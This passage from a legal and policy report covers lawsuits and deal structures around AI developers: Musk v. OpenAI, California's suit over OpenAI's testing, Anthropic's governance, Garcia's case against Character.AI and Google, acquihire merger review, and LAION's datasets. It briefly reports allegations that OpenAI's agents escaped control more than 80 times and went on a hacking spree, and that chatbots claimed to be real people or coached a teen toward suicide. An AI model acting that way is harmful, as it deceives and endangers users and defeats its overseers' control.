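On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide who was right, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had known since 2021 about the conduct he complained of, and the time limit for suing was three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested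 that the appeal would be difficult because when he learned of the conduct was a question of fact.

The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. But the trial produced evidence, including Kolter's testimony, that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. Before the trial ended, EyesOnOpenAI cited that evidence in asking Bonta to reopen the 2025 agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

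### California v. OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but the opening of his complaint reads like a case against any careless business. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. Its title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the community. Both laws apply to businesses of any legal form. The first nine paragraphs, which outline the state's case, do not mention the 2025 memorandum or the duties of a charity.

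California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also says OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

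The memorandum did not prevent the suit, because it does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. Bonta's office also seems to have received less information than it wanted. The memorandum required OpenAI to meet regularly with the office and provide timely information about its operations, but Bonta still served a subpoena in September 2026. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering it with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about.

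The complaint uses "OpenAI" for both defendants, and its opening does not distinguish between their actions. Under *Bestfoods*, control alone would not usually make the Foundation liable for the company's conduct. But the 2025 terms gave one of the Foundation's committees a direct role in safety decisions, so a court could more easily find that the Foundation had taken part in such a decision. If courts reasoned this way, a nonprofit that supervised its company closely would face more legal risk than one that left the company alone.

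Any money the state collected from the Foundation would also come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office has a duty to protect. A court order to change the testing would avoid this problem.

Other states have named more defendants. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Three of the five are limited liability companies that sit between or below the two entities California sued in OpenAI's corporate structure. Including them may reduce the risk that Florida has omitted the entity that ran ChatGPT.

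### Anthropic's trust and founders' company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also tried to keep ordinary investors from controlling its mission, but it is a public benefit corporation that has never been controlled by a charity. Fortune's report on its October 2026 filing to go public, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes two bodies that together leave public shareholders with almost no control.

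The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company and keep its vote even if they give away their other shares. The vote ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although Anthropic can amend it.

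Anthropic's trust resembles OpenAI's Foundation in that both can choose directors without needing to own most of the ordinary shares. They differ mainly in who can enforce the arrangement. Anthropic never held its business as charitable property, so it could adopt this structure without a review like OpenAI's. Its trustees and founders have no agreement with California requiring 21 days' notice of a change, and no attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity.

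These arrangements determine who runs Anthropic, but not which public rules apply to it. Like OpenAI's commercial companies, Anthropic is a for-profit company under both the FTC's statute and California's privacy act. On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards from both developers. Anthropic has to pay its own debts, and limited liability generally protects the founders' company from them, even though that company has a majority in most votes.

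## Google and Character.AI: a product built by a separate start-up

Google never bought Character.AI, the start-up whose chatbot Megan Garcia blames for her son's suicide, so her lawyers could not treat Google as a parent company. They argued instead that Google had supplied part of the product and had knowingly helped the start-up distribute it. A federal judge let both claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial.

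### From LaMDA to Character.AI

As engineers at Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a large language model trained on dialogue and stories to hold open-ended conversations. The main account of what happened next is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. At that stage a court must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true, so parts of this history are unproven.

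In 2021 the two engineers wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words because people are used to text with an accountable person behind it. Google still encouraged both men to stay and keep developing the technology. Garcia alleges that they began working on their own company while still at Google. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. Its users exchange messages with "characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists.

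In May 2023 Google agreed to provide Character.AI with cloud computing, including the specialized chips that ran the start-up's model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Around the same time, Character.AI raised $193 million from investors and launched a mobile app.

On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its language model. Google also rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up its convertible note. Character Technologies remained a separate company, which raised the question of merger review. The licence was non-exclusive, so the start-up could have licensed the model to others, but the defendants told the court in April 2025 that only Google had a licence. According to Futurism, Shazeer became a vice president at Google DeepMind and a co-leader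 of the Gemini project.

Garcia alleged that the founders had created the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. This would not strictly be regulatory arbitrage, because the rules were Google's own and both companies were subject to the same laws. But the founders' company did release a kind of product that Google had declined to release, and it had far less money to pay for any harm. Garcia never proved her allegation about motive, and she also said that Google had urged the engineers to stay, which fits poorly with Google having planned the move.

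### Why Garcia sued Google and the founders

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023. Over the following months he became withdrawn and his schoolwork suffered. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media was the cause. Setzer died in February 2024, at age 14.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, both founders, Google and its parent Alphabet, though she later dropped Alphabet from the suit. She claimed that the app was defective, that its makers had failed to warn of its dangers, and that they had deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people.

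Garcia's complaint described Character Technologies after the 2024 deal as "a shell of a company". If that was right, a verdict against the start-up alone might have been worth little, while Google could pay almost any award. But a defendant is not liable just because it is wealthy, so Garcia had to show that Google had itself done something wrong or had supplied a defective part.

The founders did not live in Florida, and Garcia conceded that the state's usual rules gave the court no power over them. Her lawyers relied on an exception that requires the same showing as veil piercing. She had to allege that the founders dominated the company, used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and injured her by doing so.

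Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" this theory. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on it and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days. She did not pierce the company's veil or decide that the founders owed anything.

### The app as a product

Strict liability applies to makers of defective products, but the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable when a reader acts on a book's contents.

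Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's strict product liability claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms that developers had programmed into the characters. This distinction may be hard to apply at trial, because a chatbot's human mannerisms appear only in the words it produces.

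The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway accepted that they could invoke their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that a language model's output is speech.

### Google as the maker of a component

Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Both are product liability claims, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker knew of the defect.

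Google replied that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app. Conway agreed that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. She cited a case in which generic manufacturers had copied drug companies' labels, and the court refused to treat the labels as components that the drug companies had supplied.

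Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design, and that the start-up's model "was invented and initially built at Google". Conway let the claim proceed on that basis.

Conway's reasoning about participation is less convincing. She based it on Google's cloud service, without which, Garcia said, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". But renting out chips to run a model is different from helping to design an app around it. Conway also cited a case in which a company designed car seats with the car maker Saturn, and the court found that this was not substantial participation.

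Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying "digital infrastructure". The ruling is narrower than that, because it relied on both the cloud service and the claim that Google had contributed its own technology. If infrastructure alone were enough, every cloud company would be a component maker for its customers' AI products.

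### Aiding and abetting

For this claim, Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google substantially assisted it. Alleging that Google should have known would not be enough.

To show what Google knew, Garcia alleged that the company's internal reports had revealed LaMDA's dangers and that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. Conway compared this with a fraud case in which a bank's investigators had looked into a customer's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity. She wrote that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the start-up was distributing a defective product.

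This inference depends on how similar the two systems were. Google's reports would be much weaker evidence about Character.AI if the start-up had trained a new model and added its own safeguards.

Google argued that it had not given substantial assistance because it was only an investor and service provider. Companies that provide routine business services do not give such assistance, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Twitter did not aid the Islamic State group merely by letting it use the same platform as everyone else. Conway distinguished Google's cloud service from Twitter's platform because Google offered the service only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, adapted it to the start-up's needs.

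Google strongly disagreed with the decision. In a statement published in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, it said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The dispute was mainly about facts that evidence at trial could have settled, such as where the model's code came from.

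### The settlements and later suits

On January 7, 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case. They also settled with other families, for a total of five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026). The filings gave no terms and contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

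So no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or knew of a defect. Conway's ruling shows that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss, but other courts do not have to follow it. The amount Google paid is also not public. If Google paid most of the money, the families got it from a company that a court might later have found not liable. Suing Google may have made little difference if the start-up paid.

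Kentucky's attorney general sued the day after the settlement. The suit names Character Technologies and both founders but not Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent. It seeks $2,000 for each willful violation.

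Google has also been sued over its own chatbot. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Like Garcia, they have to prove a defect and its effects, but they do not need a theory connecting Google to another company's product.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

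Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that "potential litigation related liabilities" had contributed to its lack of cash.

Character.AI's running costs were probably a bigger cause of its bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which the news site 404 Media obtained. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

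In December, Character.AI announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A buyer called Smirks and Pangs offered over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims Character.AI held. Siegler (2026) writes in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Disney had also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive, who brought much of his technical team with him.

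The two bids come to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024, although Google was buying different things, including the founders' return. Together they are close to the company's reported debt, so little may remain for people with new injury claims. A buyer in this kind of sale normally takes the assets without the old company's debts. Garcia's decision to sue Google as well looks prudent, because a family that sued only the start-up and won in late 2026 would have had to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

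State officials have used the bankruptcy to seek safeguards for users. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because it included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company later said it would not transfer minors' accounts or data. Forty attorneys general had warned in October that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use of the chatbots (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

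### When an originating company is answerable

The claims against Google depended on its own actions, so they did not require it to own the start-up. The same is true of a parent company's direct liability under *Bestfoods*. The table applies Conway's reasoning to the kinds of connection a developer might have with a spinout.

| Connection to the spinout | As a component maker | For aiding and abetting |
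|---|---|---|
| It once employed the founders | Not enough | Not enough |
| It published research that the spinout used | Not enough | Probably not enough, since anyone could use it |
| It contributed its own model or code | Liable if the part was defective and caused the harm | Counts as assistance, but it must also know of the wrong |
| It sold a standard cloud service | Probably not enough | Not enough |
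| It adapted its service to the spinout's product | May count as participation in the design | May count as substantial assistance |
| It had studied the dangers of the same technology | Not needed | Evidence of knowledge |

Setzer died five months before the August 2024 deal, so the licence and the rehiring could not have contributed to his death. They were at most evidence of how close the companies had been. The licence also gave Google access to the start-up's technology, whereas a component maker supplies technology to someone else.

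Families of later users might find it harder to sue Google. Character.AI cut its costs by adapting other developers' open-weight models instead of building its own. Someone harmed after that change would have to show that the product still contained Google technology.

Under Florida negligence law, a defendant must have been in a position to control the risk it created. In Garcia's case, Conway found that "Defendants" met this condition by releasing Character.AI to the public, but she did not consider separately whether Google could have stopped the release. A company that kept a veto over its spinout's products would be much easier to sue on this ground.

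Profiting from the spinout is an even weaker basis for liability. Garcia also claimed that Google had been unjustly enriched. Conway ruled that Google's access to models trained on users' conversations could not support this claim because the benefit was indirect. She let the claim proceed only on the allegation that Google had received Setzer's own data.

### Would wide liability deter start-ups?

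If former employers were liable for whatever their researchers built later, they would have a reason to make it harder for staff to leave and to refuse licences to those who did. Cloud companies might charge start-ups more or insist on inspecting their products. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, and a young company that needs this much computing depends on a large supplier. Broad liability could therefore leave more of the market to companies like Google, which have their own chips and can absorb a large verdict.

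This is a good argument against liability for past employment or standard services, but existing rules exclude most of that liability. They offer less protection against the cost of a lawsuit. A plaintiff who alleges a custom service and a shared model can get past a motion to dismiss, and the supplier then has to hand over documents and prepare for trial even if the allegations are false. Some suppliers will settle or turn away risky customers to avoid that expense.

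Using internal safety research as evidence of knowledge also puts companies that do such research at a legal disadvantage. Google's reports on LaMDA helped Garcia's case, and a company that had never studied its model would have been harder to sue for aiding and abetting. Component-maker liability doesn't create this problem, because a supplier can be liable whether or not it looked for the defect.

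The argument about start-ups is much weaker for a company that judges a model too dangerous to release and then supplies it to a spinout that will release it. Garcia accused Google of roughly this. If such a company were not liable, it could profit from the product's success, through a convertible note or a later licence, while the people harmed could recover damages only from the spinout.

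## Licence-and-hire deals and minority stakes that avoid merger review

In 2024, Google licensed the start-up Character.AI's model and rehired its founders without acquiring any shares in the company. Such deals, which lawyers call "acquihires" or "reverse acquihires", can give a large firm most of what it would want from buying a start-up, but they often fall outside the rules that require companies to report mergers in advance. Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection AI that year. Competition authorities in the United Kingdom and Brazil decided that they could review that deal because of its substance, and then cleared it.

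### What triggers a review

The US Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring another's stock or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The separate Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them. Torys (2026) gives the current threshold as $133.9 million. A deal that need not be reported can still be illegal, as FTC commissioner Mark Meador pointed out in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But without a report, the antitrust agencies may learn of a deal only after the staff have moved.

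In a licence-and-hire deal, a company hires a start-up's employees and licenses its technology without acquiring stock or assets. The employees are not the start-up's property, and under a non-exclusive licence the start-up still owns its technology and can license it to others. *Acquihires in the Spotlight* (2026) relays a law firm's view that US officials worry about companies choosing this form to avoid reporting. Because the HSR Act counts voting shares, an investor can also buy a large non-voting stake without reporting it, although the Clayton Act still applies because the investor has acquired stock.

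For the United Kingdom to review a deal as a merger, two "enterprises" must come under common ownership or control. Either the target's UK turnover must also exceed a threshold, or the two must together supply at least 25% of some product or service. Control has three levels: a controlling interest, the ability to control a company's policy (de facto control), and the ability to materially influence its policy. The last can cover a minority investor without a board seat.

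The EU's test is narrower because it covers only deals that give one company lasting control over another business. The companies' turnover must also generally exceed set thresholds, though national authorities can ask the European Commission to review a smaller deal. An AI start-up may earn too little to meet a turnover test even if a buyer would pay billions for it.

### Microsoft and Inflection

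Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. It developed its own models and a chatbot called Pi, which it designed to be a friendly companion. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The fullest account of the deal is a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It treats the following steps as one transaction:

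- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and almost all of them moved.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It agreed to lend Inflection some of its former engineers for a transition period.

The CMA removed the payments and the exact number of employees from the published decision. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the whole deal at $650 million.

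Microsoft said it had not wanted to buy Inflection, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the CMA redacted. The public record therefore does not establish that Microsoft chose this structure to avoid review.

The main legal dispute was over whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise or only "bare assets". A company that hires engineers and buys computers on the open market has acquired only the means to build a business. Microsoft argued that it had done no more than this, since each employee had chosen to resign, the offers did not depend on how many people accepted, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology.

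The CMA looked at the substance of the deal and found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately, because it received a team with shared know-how and established projects that could immediately continue its work on consumer AI. AI models quickly become outdated without people to develop them, so the CMA considered the team the core of the business. It said that the team and its know-how would have been enough for this finding even without the licence. It also noted that the job offers had depended on the agreement to give up legal claims, which makes it hard to see the hires as unconnected personal decisions.

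Inflection's UK turnover was too low to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. It counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share at 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. The total included ChatGPT because the CMA believed Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. Copilot and Pi alone might not have reached the test's 25% threshold, so Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI probably helped the CMA to review its hiring from Inflection.

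In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. Pi had very few UK users and had been unable to sustain user growth. Its rivals did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat and could have copied the features Inflection was developing. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage.

The deal never received a full EU review. Vaithyanathan (2026) reports in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that member states had referred it to the Commission, but the referral procedure was closed.

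Brazil's competition authority, CADE, took up the Microsoft-Inflection deal much later. In May 2026 it found that the companies' turnover was too low for mandatory notification, but ordered them to notify the deal within 30 days under a provision that lets it call in smaller transactions. The commissioner in charge, José Levi, reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its staff and intellectual property, so the deal had the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. Microsoft filed in June (Baumert, 2026, *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review*), and CADE had cleared the deal without restrictions by mid-July (Baumert, 2026, *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*).

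Both authorities that examined the deal's effects found no reason to stop it, so there is little evidence that it harmed competition. But CADE, Brazil's competition authority, finished its review more than two years after the staff had moved, and could hardly have sent the engineers back to Inflection if it had found a problem. On the day it ordered the Microsoft filing, CADE also dropped its case on Google and Character.AI, partly because so much time had passed. It said that dropping the case did not mean similar deals would be approved automatically in future.

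### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI raised a different problem, because its influence grew over several years. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since first investing $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. But UK law generally gives the CMA four months to act once a completed deal is public, and in 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate a company that sold nothing in the United Kingdom. By 2023 it could review the partnership only if Microsoft's material influence had since become de facto control.

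The CMA began investigating Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, so the CMA suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. After reviewing internal documents, the CMA said that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff had organized the petition for Altman's return.

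The commercial ties were stronger evidence of control. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property and was its only supplier of computing power. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it, but later changed its account and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

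On the other side, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI had found new investors and made a deal with Apple. The CMA gave particular weight to new computing terms that Microsoft announced in January 2025, about six weeks before the decision. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI obtain extra capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training, which made the $100 billion Stargate data center project possible. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models.

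In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. It therefore found no change of control and had no power to review the partnership. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports a complaint by the campaign group Foxglove that government pressure to promote growth had "defanged" the CMA. However, OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests several times, which supports the CMA's conclusion independently of any such pressure.

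Vaithyanathan's more substantial criticism is that having several suppliers, which is usually good for competition, was also the evidence that placed the partnership outside merger review. She notes that the terms soon changed again, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization. That change seems to support the CMA's conclusion, because it further reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. The CMA also linked the January terms to OpenAI's demand for computing power, and nothing published shows that the companies changed the terms to escape review.

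The larger weakness is the time limit. An investor can gain material influence while a start-up is too small to interest regulators. That influence can then grow with the start-up for years without reaching the next legal threshold, as happened with OpenAI.

Other reviews also went no further than the question of control. Vaithyanathan reports that Germany's Federal Cartel Office decided that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI was not subject to merger control. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, mainly because their computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. In Brazil, CADE dismissed a case about Microsoft's stake of under 5% in the French developer Mistral.

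### Later deals and the US response

The largest licence-and-hire deal so far is between Nvidia and Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The US Justice Department soon began examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review, and later sent it a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

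Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the price of the deal at $17 billion. Groq was valued at $7 billion before the deal, according to 许, in *规避反垄断审查？*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Nvidia paid more than twice Groq's value for a licence that Groq can also sell to others, which suggests that Nvidia wanted more than the licence. This doesn't prove that Nvidia acquired Groq, which still runs a cloud business. Stanciuc expects the case to be difficult because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

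The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would give the company control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In the Groq case, by contrast, officials first have to establish that the deal counts as an acquisition.

Newsday reports that three US senators had already called for an investigation after Amazon's 2024 deal with Adept, a San Francisco start-up. The prices below come from press reports.

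| Deal | Price | Form | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept (AI agents), 2024 | Not published | Licence, and hiring of founders and other staff | Call by three senators for an investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI (training data), 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% stake without votes, and hiring of the chief executive | None in Vaithyanathan's survey of merger reviews |
| Google and Windsurf (coding tools), 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence, and hiring of the chief executive and other staff | Investigation by CADE, opened in May 2026 |
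| Nvidia and Groq (AI chips), 2025 | $17 billion, or $20 billion in some reports | Non-exclusive licence, and hiring of the founder and other executives | Justice Department inquiry |

The FTC has shown interest in these deals but has not settled how the law applies to them. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to check that they were not "an attempt to get around" merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In June he told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at finding the deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

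The FTC has also lost a source of information. A federal court struck down an expanded version of the HSR form in the first half of 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). However, the longer form would not have helped with unreported deals.

### What this means for safety oversight

Merger authorities protect competition, so they would not normally test a start-up's models or ask whether its safeguards will survive a deal. When a deal avoids review, the main loss for safety is information. The CMA could demand internal documents and find out who controlled OpenAI's computing supply and to what extent, though it redacted much of the detail. When companies do not have to report a deal, officials may not learn who will run the start-up's products until the people who built them have left.

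The National Association of Attorneys General warns that a start-up can remain legally independent while losing the people and technology it needed to compete. It may also lose the people it needs to keep its product safe. Inflection continued to offer Pi after its deal with Microsoft, but its new employees needed help from former staff who had moved to Microsoft. A start-up in this position remains responsible for its product, but it may have neither the expertise to fix a dangerous fault nor the money to pay for the harm.

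A firm that only licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff generally does not take on the start-up's liabilities, as the surviving company in a full merger would. People with claims over the start-up's past conduct therefore have to rely on whatever money it has left. The public may be better protected from harm by future products, since engineers who move to Microsoft or Google work for a company that can afford more safety staff and pay larger damages.

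### The case against a wider test

Licence-and-hire deals can be a reasonable exit for a start-up that cannot keep up with larger rivals. According to evidence given to the CMA, Microsoft's deal with Inflection let Inflection's team continue its work with Microsoft's resources, while the remaining company turned to business customers. Investors can also recover some of their money. If regulators made such exits much harder, investors might invest less in future challengers to Google or Microsoft. This is a weaker argument against reviewing these deals than against prohibiting them, because a start-up can still complete a deal that regulators clear. But a long review could harm the start-up if employees leave while they wait.

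A wider test could also burden ordinary hiring. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer at Steptoe, said after the Inflection decision that a "vast number" of companies might have to assess whether recruiting staff counted as a merger. The CMA's reasoning is narrower, since it depended on nearly the whole team moving together and continuing its earlier work. Regulators could also look for payments to the start-up or its investors, because an employer that recruits a few engineers does not usually pay their old company to give up its legal claims.

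Minority stakes are harder to sort this way. Vaithyanathan, who is sympathetic to a wider test, accepts that a standard broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. Many investors have vetoes that protect their money, and many start-ups depend on one cloud supplier. The CMA found no "bright line" between material influence and control, even with Microsoft's and OpenAI's internal documents.

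## Research status: LAION's datasets and the EU research exemption

Companies can benefit from work that a nonprofit does under rules meant for research, even if they neither own nor control that work. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions, and companies trained commercial image generators on it. German courts have so far upheld LAION's right to copy the images, but that right does not pass to the companies.

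### How LAION built its datasets

LAION stands for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. Its members founded it in July 2021, according to the German text of the judgment LG Hamburg (2024). *LAION Roars* reports that volunteers assembled LAION-5B, the organization's largest dataset, for about $10,000.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text that describes them. Pesch (2025), who published a translation of the judgment with a commentary, describes how LAION produced these pairs:

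1. It took an existing US dataset of image addresses and the captions that went with them.
2. It downloaded the images from those addresses.
3. It used software to compare each image with its caption, and dropped the pairs that did not match well enough.
4. It published the addresses and captions of the rest, without the images.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, and Google used a LAION dataset for its Imagen model. Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit of the dataset found pornography and racist slurs, according to Fortune (2023).

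The court record contains less information about who paid for the data. Robert Kneschke, a photographer who sued LAION, told the court that a company had financed LAION-5B and placed its employees in important positions at the nonprofit. The published judgment omits the name, but it confirms that one of LAION's co-founders ran machine learning operations at the company and that another member was a research scientist there. Kneschke also produced a 2021 chat in which a co-founder allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000.

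### "AI data laundering" and LAION's defence

In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called such arrangements "AI data laundering", arguing that outsourcing data collection and training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (reprinted in Nieman Lab, 2022). He accepted that no one yet knew whether training on copyrighted work was illegal, but thought infringement would be harder to prove if the collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

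The word "laundering" suggests a plan, but the Hamburg court did not find that a company had created LAION to escape copyright law. LAION says it wanted to open up AI research. Its co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, told Bloomberg that the group wanted to make sure large technology companies weren't the only ones with large amounts of training data. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the data for everyone, because most universities and small start-ups cannot search the web for images on this scale, as Google can.

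When Kneschke asked LAION to remove his photos in 2023, it replied that it only kept links to images already on the public internet, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The published dataset does contain links rather than images, but LAION had to download the images to check their captions, and Kneschke sued over the downloaded copy.

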